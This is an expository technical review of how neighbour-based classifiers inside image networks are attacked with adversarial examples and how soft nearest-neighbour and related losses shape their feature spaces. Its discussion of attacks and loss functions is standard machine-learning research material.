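# Training feature spaces for neighbour-based robustness with soft nearest-neighbour losses

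## Nearest-neighbour decisions inside a neural network, and how they are attacked

A neural network that classifies images is a chain of functions, or layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, and each layer after that computes a new list from the previous one. The last layer's list contains a score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The layers before the last are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, using many labelled examples, until the correct class scores highest. Early hidden layers usually respond to simple shapes and colours, and later ones respond to combinations that correspond more closely to the class.

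A hidden layer of a neural network turns each image into a vector. These vectors, together with a measure of the distance between them, form the layer's feature space. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier stores the vectors of all the training images. To classify a new image, it finds the k stored vectors closest to the new image's vector and takes a vote of their labels, without using the network's final scores.

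Suppose a hidden layer has only two outputs (real ones can have tens of thousands). Three training images of a handwritten 4 have the features (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and three images of a 9 have (5, 5), (4, 5) and (5, 4). A new image of a 4 has the features (2, 2). With k = 3, its neighbours are the three 4s, at distances 1, 1 and 1.41, while the closest 9 is 3.61 away, so the vote is unanimous. An attacker then alters the pixels slightly, which moves the features to (3.1, 3.1). The three nearest neighbours are now two 9s and a 4, so the label changes to 9, though the split vote might make a careful user suspicious. If the features move to (3.4, 3.4), all three neighbours are 9s, and the user can't tell from the vote that anything is wrong.

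### Adversarial examples and their limits

The altered 4 is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed within a small, stated limit so that the model errs. The definition needs this limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier can be robust to that.

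The change to an image is usually measured in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but only slightly. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the straight-line length of the whole change, so the attacker may alter many pixels slightly or a few pixels more heavily. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard case is an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 images, or eight brightness steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use that limit for most of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving every one of them by 8/255 produces a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, over three times the $\ell_2$ limit. An $\ell_2$ limit of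 0.5 also lets the attacker move one number by 0.5, about sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits. Robust accuracy, the share of images a model still gets right under a named attack, is therefore hard to interpret unless the limit is also given.

The experiments draw on a handful of public image collections:

- MNIST: handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, in grey. It is the easiest of the set, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is a generous 0.3.
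- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers, 32 × 32 pixels, labelled by digit.
- GTSRB: traffic signs in 43 classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100: the same format with a hundred classes, and the same limit of 8/255.
- ImageNet: much larger photographs of everyday things in a thousand classes, often with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

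To find a damaging change inside the limit, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at or near the original image $x$, works out which direction for each pixel would increase the model's loss $L$ (its penalty for a wrong answer), takes a small step that way, and pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed outside. Then it repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

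Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the pulling back.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead look for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

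The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, it generates adversarial examples against the current weights, and training then updates the weights to reduce the loss on those examples. If the search found the worst change to each image, a small loss would guarantee robustness. PGD finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst, so the evidence for robustness is only empirical. The strength of the search matters a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at the larger limits, the network became robust to that attack but not to PGD. Training with seven steps per image worked better on CIFAR-10, giving 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture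 with ordinary training.

### Deep kNN and the credibility score

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, run the neighbour search at every layer of an already trained network and ask how well the layers agree. For an input $x$ and a candidate label $j$, they collect the $k$ closest training examples at each layer (75 in their experiments) and count, over all the layers, the neighbours whose label is not $j$. This count is the nonconformity $\alpha(x, j)$. To judge whether a count is high, they compute the same quantity for a calibration set, some 750 labelled images held out from training and testing, each with its true label. The support for $j$ is the fraction of calibration images that did no better:

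$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of calibration counts. Deep kNN predicts the label with the largest $p_j$, and that largest value is the prediction's credibility. With four layers there are 300 neighbours; if 30 of them disagree with the best label, and only 12% of calibration images had 30 or more dissenters, the credibility is 0.12. The reasoning behind the score is that an adversarial example starts out looking like its true class and ends up scored as another, so somewhere along the chain its neighbours must change, and the disagreement between early and late layers should show up in the count.

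### What the defender wants, and what the attacker aims at

A defender may want correct classification under attack, so that an altered image of a 4 is still classified as a 4. Or the defender may settle for detection, which looks easier because the system can get the label wrong as long as it flags the image and declines to answer. But every threshold strict enough to catch adversarial examples also rejects some genuine images, and robust accuracy alone does not measure those rejections.

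Deep kNN on an ordinarily trained network was mainly meant to detect adversarial inputs. On MNIST images that Papernot and McDaniel attacked with a close relative of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.25, the network alone had 0.7% accuracy and deep kNN had 16.8%, which is still poor. However, the wrong predictions mostly had low credibility, as intended. Papernot and Frosst state in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that they do not claim the underlying network has become robust.

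Those attacks targeted the network's ordinary output, the class scores, and Papernot and McDaniel then checked the nearest neighbours of the resulting inputs. An attacker who knows about the neighbour search can target it directly and try to move an input's features close to those of training examples from the wrong class. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. For a kNN classifier, that knowledge includes k, the distance measure and the stored training examples, which serve the same role as the weights in an ordinary classifier.

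Robustness to an attack on a network's output is weak evidence of robustness to an attack on the neighbours. An attacker can flip the output by pushing the final scores just across a boundary, while the hidden features stay close to where they began. In Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST results, deep kNN kept 94.4% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the network's output, but only 16.8% against the PGD-like attack, which continues after the output has flipped. The 94.4% probably reflects how little the Carlini–Wagner attack disturbed the features more than how hard they are to disturb. Attacks computed on a different model also overstate robustness. Seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when it used that network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when it used those of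 an independently trained copy.

Papernot and McDaniel tried an attack that pushed an image's first-layer features towards those of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at a perturbation limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1, though they noted that many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to humans. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) then reduced deep kNN's accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.2. The earlier feature attack had reduced it to 88.91% at the same limit.

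Papernot and Frosst objected that this did not settle the matter. Most of the new adversarial examples had low credibility, so a defender who used the score as intended would have caught them, and some had really changed their meaning, such as 3s whose loops had closed into 8s. They are right that changing the vote is different from evading the detector. But Sitawarin and Wagner had also found that rejecting every image with credibility below 0.1 lowers accuracy on clean MNIST images to 91.15% and still lets through 28% of the adversarial examples at a limit of 0.2, or 43% at 0.3. They had not designed their attack to raise credibility, either. When they constrained it by $\ell_2$ length instead, at about the average length of the earlier changes, it left deep kNN with 0.6% accuracy, and the successful examples had a mean credibility of 0.38, against 0.66 for clean images. None of these results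 directly tests an attacker who optimises for credibility, so the detection claim was strictly speaking still open, though the evidence for it was not encouraging.

### When a defence only looks strong

Another reason to distrust a high robust accuracy for a neighbour vote is gradient masking, where a defence looks strong only because gradient-based attacks miss errors that exist. PGD follows a gradient, but the vote count changes only in jumps, when one neighbour replaces another as the features move. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so someone who runs PGD directly on the vote will find no adversarial examples and may report a very robust classifier.

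The problem is common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking of some kind. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, within the limits the defences had set for themselves. They also list symptoms that a reader can look for in a results table:

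- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it;
- random guessing inside the limit finds errors that the gradient attack missed;
- a much larger limit does not make the attack more successful;
- accuracy stays above zero even with no limit at all.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly, but a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of them.

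Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to prevent careless testing. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so there is no tuning to get wrong. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth uses random search instead of gradients, which makes it useful where gradient masking has disabled the others. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that use no randomness, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. In 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The best model in the comparison at a perturbation limit of 8/255, also adversarially trained, scored 59.53%.

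Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, which matters for neighbour-based defences because all four AutoAttack attacks work from the class scores. AutoAttack therefore tests a network's ordinary output but not a neighbour search on its hidden layers.

AutoAttack can miss many successful attacks even on defences that do produce scores. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that combines predictions from several hidden layers, somewhat like deep kNN. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 11% under attacks adapted to its design, on a sample of 100 test images. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size, which one of the defence's inventors found.

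### Features trained for the vote

Deep kNN does not change how the network is trained. Ordinary training rewards correct final scores, but it does not directly reward a hidden layer for keeping an image among the right neighbours when its pixels change slightly. Papernot and Frosst considered adversarial training as a remedy but decided against it because, they argued, it forces the defender to react to attacks already known. They instead changed the training objective to shape the distances between features, using the soft nearest-neighbour loss, which measures how close examples of different classes lie relative to examples of the same class. Other researchers have tried other losses, with and without adversarial examples in the training data. The question is whether any of these losses can produce features on which the neighbour vote stays correct even when an attacker targets the vote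 itself.

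## The soft nearest-neighbour loss and its relatives

The jumps that make a neighbour vote hard to attack with gradients also make it hard to train, because a tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves the number of correct votes unchanged. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues (2004), in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, got round this by making the choice of neighbour random. Each training point $i$ picks one other point $j$, with closer points likelier, and takes over its label. The probability of picking $j$ is

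$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\|Ax_i - Ax_j\|^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|Ax_i - Ax_k\|^2}}$$

where $A$ is a matrix that stretches, rotates or flattens the input space. It is the only thing that training adjusts. The sum of $p_{ij}$ over the points of $i$'s own class gives $p_i$, the chance that point $i$ ends up with the right label. This chance varies smoothly with $A$, so training can follow its gradient.

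Goldberger and colleagues maximised the sum of the $p_i$, which is the expected number of correctly labelled points. They also tried maximising the sum of $\log p_i$ and got very similar results. The negative mean of $\log p_i$ is the soft nearest-neighbour loss without a temperature.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, replaced the matrix with a neural network that turns each MNIST image into 30 numbers. A kNN classifier on those numbers had an error rate of 1.00% to 1.08%, depending on k, compared with 1.6% for the best ordinarily trained network they cite. In their experiments, the expected count worked slightly better than the logarithm. They suspected that the logarithm is too hard on outliers. The arithmetic supports this. If a stray point's $p_i$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the expected count drops by only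 0.009, while the logarithmic penalty rises by 2.3. Later work still settled on the logarithm. Both methods were meant to make the vote more accurate on unaltered data, and neither paper considered an attacker.

### The formula, and four points on a line

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, added the temperature $T$ and applied the loss to the hidden layers of ordinary classifiers. For a batch of $b$ examples with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the loss is

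$$\ell(x, y, T) = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/T}}$$

The innermost term, $\|x_i - x_j\|^2$, is the squared distance between two examples' features. Dividing it by $T$ and taking the negative exponential gives a weight that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. The numerator adds up the weights of the other examples in $i$'s class, and the denominator adds up the weights of all other examples. Their ratio is the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour is in $i$'s class. The negative logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and very large when it is close to 0. The loss is the average of these values over the batch. A high loss means that the classes are mixed together, which Frosst and colleagues call entanglement.

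Take four points at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, with labels A, A, B, B, and let $T = 1$. The point at 1 has squared distances of 1 to the other A, and of 4 and 9 to the two Bs. The weights are $e^{-1} = 0.3679$, $e^{-4} = 0.0183$ and $e^{-9} = 0.0001$, so its term is

$$-\log \frac{0.3679}{0.3679 + 0.0183 + 0.0001} = -\log 0.952 = 0.049$$

The point at 0 is further from the Bs and contributes 0.0003. The layout is symmetrical, so the two Bs contribute the same amounts as the two As, and the average is about 0.025. If the labels are A, B, A, B instead, the only other point in the same class as the point at 1 is at 4. Its numerator falls to 0.0001, its probability falls to 0.0003, and its loss term rises to 8.05.

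| Labels at 0, 1, 3, 4 | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$ | $T \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.025 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| A, B, A, B | 8.02 | 1.45 | 1.10 |

At $T = 10$, the three weights for the point at 1 become 0.90, 0.67 and 0.41, so distant points count for more relative to close ones, and the losses for the two labellings are much closer.

### Minimising over temperature

Goldberger and colleagues did not use a temperature, but they noticed that scaling up the whole matrix $A$ has the same effect as using fewer neighbours. Multiplying every feature by $c$ multiplies the squared distances by $c^2$, which is the same as dividing $T$ by $c^2$. With a fixed temperature, a network can therefore lower the loss by scaling up its features. If the four positions in the example are multiplied by $\sqrt{10}$, the loss for A, A, B, B at $T = 10$ falls from 0.65 to 0.025, even though the order of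 each point's neighbours does not change.

Frosst and colleagues remove this freedom by taking the lowest loss that any temperature gives:

$$\ell'(x, y) = \min_{T} \; \ell(x, y, T)$$

Their paper prints "arg min", which would be the best temperature itself, but the text defines the quantity as the minimum value. In practice they start from a preset $T$ and improve it by gradient descent each time they compute the loss, adjusting $1/T$ because they found that more stable. *σ²R Loss* (2020), a paper on a different loss, instead restates the formula with $T$ fixed during training. Results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

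When the loss is minimised over temperature, it doesn't depend on the scale of the features. If every feature is multiplied by $c$, the loss at temperature $c^2T$ equals the old loss at $T$, so the minimum over temperatures is unchanged. This is a sensible property for robustness. Doubling the features doubles the distance to the nearest wrong-class example, but it also doubles how far a given pixel change moves the features, so an attacker doesn't need a larger pixel change.

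The minimum over $T$ also has a ceiling. As $T$ grows, every weight approaches 1, and each point's ratio approaches the share of its own class among the other examples in the batch. The loss then approaches the chance level, which is the loss from picking neighbours uniformly at random, so the minimum can't be higher than that. In the four-point example, one of the three other points shares each point's class, so the ceiling is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. A batch with ten examples from each of ten classes has a ceiling of $-\ln(9/99) = 2.40$, and larger balanced batches bring that down towards $\ln 10 = 2.30$. At a fixed temperature the loss can be far worse than chance, as the 8.02 in the table shows.

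As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to the single nearest neighbour. If every point's nearest neighbour in the batch has the right class, lowering $T$ can push the loss as close to 0 as one likes, even if the nearest wrong-class example is only slightly further away. In such a batch, minimising exactly over $T$ therefore gives the same value for wide and tiny feature margins. A few gradient steps from a preset temperature won't reach that limit, so the version people actually compute is probably somewhat more informative. To train for wide margins, it seems better to fix both the temperature and the scale of the features, so that scaling up the features can't lower the loss.

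### A class can have several clusters

A low loss requires only that each point have some points of its own class nearby, and the rest of the class can be anywhere. Suppose class A occupies positions 0, 1, 20 and 21, and class B occupies 10, 11, 30 and 31. At $T = 1$, every point is at distance 1 from another point of its class and at least 9 from any point of the other class. The ratio is within $10^{-34}$ of 1 and the loss is practically zero, even though each class is split in two by points of the other.

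Frosst and colleagues checked this on points in a plane, drawing each class from two separate clouds. After they moved the points by gradient descent to minimise the loss, every class still had both clouds. Goldberger and colleagues had shown something similar with five classes arranged in concentric rings, plus a dimension of pure noise. Their method found the projection that shows the rings, which would be hard to find with a method designed for one compact cluster per class.

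Splitting a class into separate clusters is mostly harmless for a kNN classifier, because the vote depends only on the nearest examples. Curly 2s and straight 2s, for example, can sit in different places. But a low loss is not evidence that a class has gathered in one region, and the class may have clusters of other classes on several sides.

### Triplet loss

The triplet loss compares distances without probabilities. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it to train a network for face recognition, where each person is a class. For an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ (another picture of the same person) and a negative $n$ (a picture of someone else), the loss is

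$$\ell_{\text{triplet}} = \sum_{(a,p,n)} \max\big(0,\; \|x_a - x_p\|^2 - \|x_a - x_n\|^2 + m\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin, 0.2 in their experiments. They scale every feature vector to length 1, which stops the network from meeting the margin by inflating the features. A triplet costs nothing once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least $m$ in squared distance.

The connection with the soft nearest-neighbour loss is easiest to see with only one positive and one negative in the batch. The anchor's term in the soft loss then becomes

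$$\log\Big(1 + e^{(\|x_a - x_p\|^2 - \|x_a - x_n\|^2)/T}\Big)$$

which is a smoothed version of the triplet formula with no margin. Take the anchor at 1 again, with its positive at 0 and the negative at 3. The soft loss at $T = 1$ is 0.049, so training continues to push the points apart a little. The triplet loss is $\max(0, 1 - 4 + 0.2) = 0$, so training leaves them where they are.

Most triplets are like this, with nothing left to learn from, and the choice of triplets matters a great deal. Schroff and colleagues report that choosing the negative closest to the anchor can make the network collapse early in training, giving every image the same features. This can happen because a triplet whose negative is closer than its positive has a loss above $m$, and collapse reduces that loss to exactly $m$. Schroff and colleagues instead picked "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor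 than the positive but still inside the margin. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) likewise describes performance as highly dependent on the sampling strategy.

The soft loss requires no such choice because its weights already concentrate on the closest examples, so the negatives nearest the anchor have the most influence on training.

### Supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, also scale the feature vectors to length 1, but they use every example in the batch. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of drawing neighbour $j$, as in the soft loss with temperature $T$, and let $P(i)$ be the set of other examples in $i$'s class. Averaged over the batch, their loss is

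$$\ell_{\text{supcon}} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log p_{ij}$$

They write it with inner products instead of distances, and with a temperature $\tau$. For vectors of length 1, $\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j$, so the two forms agree when $T = 2\tau$. Their usual $\tau$ of 0.1 corresponds to $T = 0.2$.

The soft nearest-neighbour loss sums the probabilities of all same-class points before taking the logarithm, whereas the supervised contrastive loss takes the logarithm for each same-class point and then averages. Khosla and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet. Their summed version differs from the soft nearest-neighbour loss only by a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Taking separate logarithms gave 78.7% accuracy, and summing first gave 67.4%. They attribute the gap to the gradients, since averaging over same-class points makes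 training steadier.

Moving the logarithm is a small change to the formula, but it also largely removes a class's freedom to form several clusters. For example, eight feature vectors might lie on a circle in coincident pairs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with the pairs labelled A, B, A, B. At $\tau = 0.1$ the soft loss is only about 0.0002, because every point coincides with another of the same class. The supervised contrastive loss is 13.3, because each point also has two points of the same class on the opposite side of the circle, and each of those contributes its own logarithm. This loss falls to 1.10 if each class gathers in a single spot, with A opposite B.

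These accuracies come from a linear classifier, not from a vote among neighbours. Khosla and colleagues compute the loss on the output of a small extra network, discard that network after training, and then train the classifier on the layer before it. A kNN search on that earlier layer therefore uses features that the loss shaped only indirectly.

| Loss | Examples that count for each anchor | Length of the feature vectors | Batch size |
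|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nearest-neighbour (Frosst and colleagues) | all others in the batch, with classmates pooled | free | 256 for the smaller networks |
| Triplet (Schroff and colleagues) | one positive and one negative at a time | 1 | about 1,800 |
| Supervised contrastive (Khosla and colleagues) | all others in the batch, with a separate term for each classmate | 1 | up to 6,144 images, two views of each |

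Frosst and colleagues measure entanglement with cosine distance in networks with large hidden layers to keep the calculation stable. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the soft loss also does not depend on their lengths.

### Maximising instead of minimising

Unusually, Frosst and colleagues also train hidden layers to maximise the soft loss, so as to mix the classes. The soft loss differs more from the triplet loss when maximised than when minimised. When they moved random points in a plane to minimise either loss, the classes separated in much the same way. But maximising the triplet loss crowded the points onto a ring, while maximising the soft loss spread them over the whole space. This is probably because the push between two points in a triplet grows with the distance between them, so all the points drift to the edge, whereas the weights in the soft loss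 make distant points nearly irrelevant.

Minimising over temperature also matters here because it caps the loss at the chance level, where further stretching or mixing does not increase the bonus. With the temperature fixed at $T = 1$, stretching the A, B, A, B example tenfold raises the loss from 8 to about 800, so a network could increase its bonus without limit by scaling up its features. Using vectors of length 1 also caps the supervised contrastive loss, at $2/\tau$ plus the logarithm of the number of other examples in the batch, but Khosla and colleagues only minimise that loss.

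### Batch size and cost

Computing the soft loss requires the distance between every pair of examples. The 60,000 MNIST training images form 1.8 billion pairs, and their distances would have to be recomputed at every training step because the features change, so researchers compute the loss on batches. A batch of 256 has 32,640 pairs. Doubling the batch size quadruples the number of pairs, and computing each distance involves every feature in the layer. The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the batch size. Khosla and colleagues reduce the computation per distance by first reducing each image to 128 numbers.

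In a small batch, some images may also have no other image of their class. In a random batch of 128 images from ten equally common classes, each image has about 13 others from its class. With a hundred classes, about 28% of images have none, and with a thousand classes about 88% have none. The numerator of the soft loss is then zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the code has to skip those images or adjust the formula. Schroff and colleagues avoid this by including around 40 pictures of each person in a batch. Khosla and colleagues include two randomly altered copies of every image, which guarantees at least one positive. They also tried keeping 8,192 feature vectors from earlier batches in memory. With only 256 new images at a time, this reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly better than the batch of 6,144.

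The harder problem for a neighbour-based defence is that the loss compares examples only within a batch, while the classifier searches the full training set. On CIFAR-10, a kNN classifier compares an image with 50,000 stored examples, 45,000 of them from other classes. A batch of 128 contains about 115 examples from other classes and has roughly a 0.25% chance of including a given image's closest wrong-class example. A batch can therefore look well separated while the full training set contains wrong-class examples much closer to the same images, and an attacker who knows the stored examples will target those.

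## Training hidden layers to mix the classes

Frosst and colleagues trained their networks to raise the soft nearest-neighbour loss in the hidden layers, which mixes the classes there, while the last layer still had to tell the classes apart. Minimising the loss would seem the more obvious choice, because a neighbour vote is most accurate when the classes are separated, and they accept that it would widen the margins between classes. They hoped that mixing the classes would lead to fewer mistakes on new images and more trustworthy credibility scores from deep kNN. They state that they do not claim robustness to adversarial examples.

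### The objective

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Frosst and colleagues add a soft nearest-neighbour term for every hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f^{k}(x), y\big) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ell'\big(f^{i}(x), y\big), \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $f^i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ for a batch $x$, layer $k$ is the last layer, which outputs the class scores, and $\ell'$ is the soft loss minimised over temperature. Training minimises the whole expression. Because $\alpha$ is negative, a higher soft loss lowers the total, so the extra term works as a bonus for mixing. If $\alpha$ is −0.1, for example, and the loss in one hidden layer rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the total falls by 0.1. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.995 on every image would lower the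 total by about the same amount. Training therefore leads to more mixing and slightly less certain answers. The bonus stops growing once mixing reaches the chance level.

A network can mix the classes in one layer and separate them in the next. Suppose a hidden layer has two outputs, one for how far a digit slants and another that is 0 for a 4 and 1 for a 9. Two 4s have the features (0, 0) and (4, 0), and two 9s have (0, 1) and (4, 1). Each point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class, at distance 1, while the other point of its own class is 4 away. The soft loss is at its ceiling of 1.10, and a neighbour vote with k = 1 gets all four points wrong. The next layer can still classify all four correctly by using only the second output.

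The slant is an example of what Frosst and colleagues call class-independent structure. Google's patent document on the method, *Neural network training using the soft nearest neighbor loss*, calls a feature class-independent if its value may be similar for inputs of different classes.

The paper isn't quite consistent about where the mixing should happen. Its introduction says that feature-extracting hidden layers benefit from mixing "unlike the penultimate layer", yet the formula adds the bonus to every layer before the class scores, including the penultimate one. This matters for a neighbour-based defence because neighbours are usually most informative about the class in the late layers of an ordinary classifier.

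### The case for class-independent clusters

Frosst and colleagues argue that a hidden layer should group images by similarities that cut across the classes, and that this also spreads each class out. If training instead gathers each class into its own cluster, a test image gets the label of the cluster it lands in, but an image that lands outside every cluster has no meaningful neighbours, and the network may treat it inconsistently. Deep kNN counts an input's neighbours from its predicted class, and when the classes are mixed, an odd input should have fewer of these than a normal input has.

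Papernot and Frosst give two hypotheses about why the neighbour search might improve. Mixing the classes could make their clusters spread out and overlap in the ambiguous regions between them, so that an ambiguous image has neighbours from more than one class. It could also push outliers further from the training data, because outliers share none of the features that the network uses for real images.

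The method needs partial mixing, in which normal images keep a steady surplus of same-class neighbours and odd ones do not. If a layer mixed ten equally common classes perfectly, about 90% of any input's neighbours would have a different label from it, and counting them would not help the defender tell normal inputs from odd ones. Suppose deep kNN looks at 300 neighbours, and clean images in an ordinary network have anywhere from 0 to 60 with a different label. An adversarial image with 40 such neighbours passes as normal. If clean images in an entangled network (one trained with the bonus) always have between 140 and 160, an adversarial image with 200 stands out, even though the layer as a whole is much more mixed.

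So mixing needn't hurt detection, but detection depends on how steady the count is for normal images, and the loss does not reward steadiness. If anything, training for a high loss at a given temperature favours uneven probabilities, because the loss is logarithmic. Two points that each have a probability of 0.5 of drawing a same-class neighbour give an average loss of 0.69, while two points with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give 1.20. Whether entangled networks end up with steady counts has to be tested by experiment.

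The other worry is that mixing brings wrong-class examples closer, leaving an attacker less distance to cover. Frosst and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily follow, citing an adversarially trained MNIST network whose convolutional layers were more mixed than those of its ordinary counterpart. They also cite a result by Mahloujifar and colleagues that links concentrated data to vulnerability, but it lends the argument little support because it concerns how the inputs are distributed, not how a network arranges its features.

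### Accuracy on unaltered images

Frosst and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on MNIST, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing in the MNIST format). For CIFAR-10 they used a 15-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They ran the small network four times per data set and the residual network 100 times, with and without the bonus.

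| Test accuracy | Best, entangled | Best, ordinary | Average, entangled | Average, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.23% | 98.83% | 99.16% | 98.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.48% | 90.42% | 91.06% | 90.25% |
| SVHN | 88.81% | 87.63% | misprinted | misprinted |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.22% | 90.78% | 89.90% | 89.71% |

The preprint's SVHN averages of 89.90% and 89.71% can't be right, since they are higher than the best SVHN runs and identical to the CIFAR-10 averages. The preprint's abstract reports "improved generalization", while the abstract of Frosst and colleagues' published version reports "marginally improved generalization", which fits the numbers better.

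On MNIST, the best entangled network made 77 errors in 10,000 images, and the best ordinary one made 117. On CIFAR-10, the average difference is 19 images in 10,000, or 0.19 percentage points, which is probably a real effect. The best of the 100 entangled runs was 1.3 points above their average. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution usually lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so single runs seem to have a standard deviation of around half a point. The difference between two averages of 100 runs should then have a standard error of about 0.07 points, and 0.19 is nearly three times that. However, two runs of the same network will typically differ by more than this average difference.

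Frosst and colleagues left out dropout and other regularisers (methods that keep a network from memorising its training data) to isolate the effect of the loss, so their comparison does not show whether mixing helps a network that already uses them. They do have evidence that the bonus itself acts as a regulariser. When they deliberately trained for too long on SVHN, the entangled network began to overfit about 5,000 steps later than the ordinary one, and it overfitted less. These results come from training curves averaged over two runs of each network.

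They also used an automatic search to set $\alpha$, including its sign. Over 64 training runs on CIFAR-10, the search tuned the learning rate, the starting temperature and $\alpha$ together, picking new settings based on earlier results. The allowed range included positive values of $\alpha$, which separate the classes, but the search settled on large negative ones. This is decent evidence that mixing helps accuracy in that network. However, a search of this kind does most of its runs where accuracy already looks good, so the rejected settings get few runs. It also measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so it doesn't show which sign is better for a neighbour search under attack.

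Other regularisers have the opposite effect on the features, at least late in the network. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared networks trained on ImageNet with several losses and regularisers. All of them separated the classes in the penultimate layer more than plain cross-entropy did, and the paper partly attributes their higher accuracy to this separation. The separation also made the features worse for other tasks when a linear classifier was trained on them without changing them. This supports the idea that tight classes discard information that cuts across them. It doesn't support mixing as a general way to raise accuracy, but the comparison covers only the penultimate layer, which Frosst and colleagues exempt from mixing in their introduction.

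### Credibility under attack

The detection test compares an entangled and an ordinary network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, with deep kNN running on both. Frosst and colleagues attacked each network in four ways:

- the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient;
- the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, run for 1,000 steps of 0.01;
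- BIM on a substitute network that the attacker had trained with the same mixing bonus, with the results then transferred to the target;
- BIM on a substitute trained with cross-entropy alone, again transferred.

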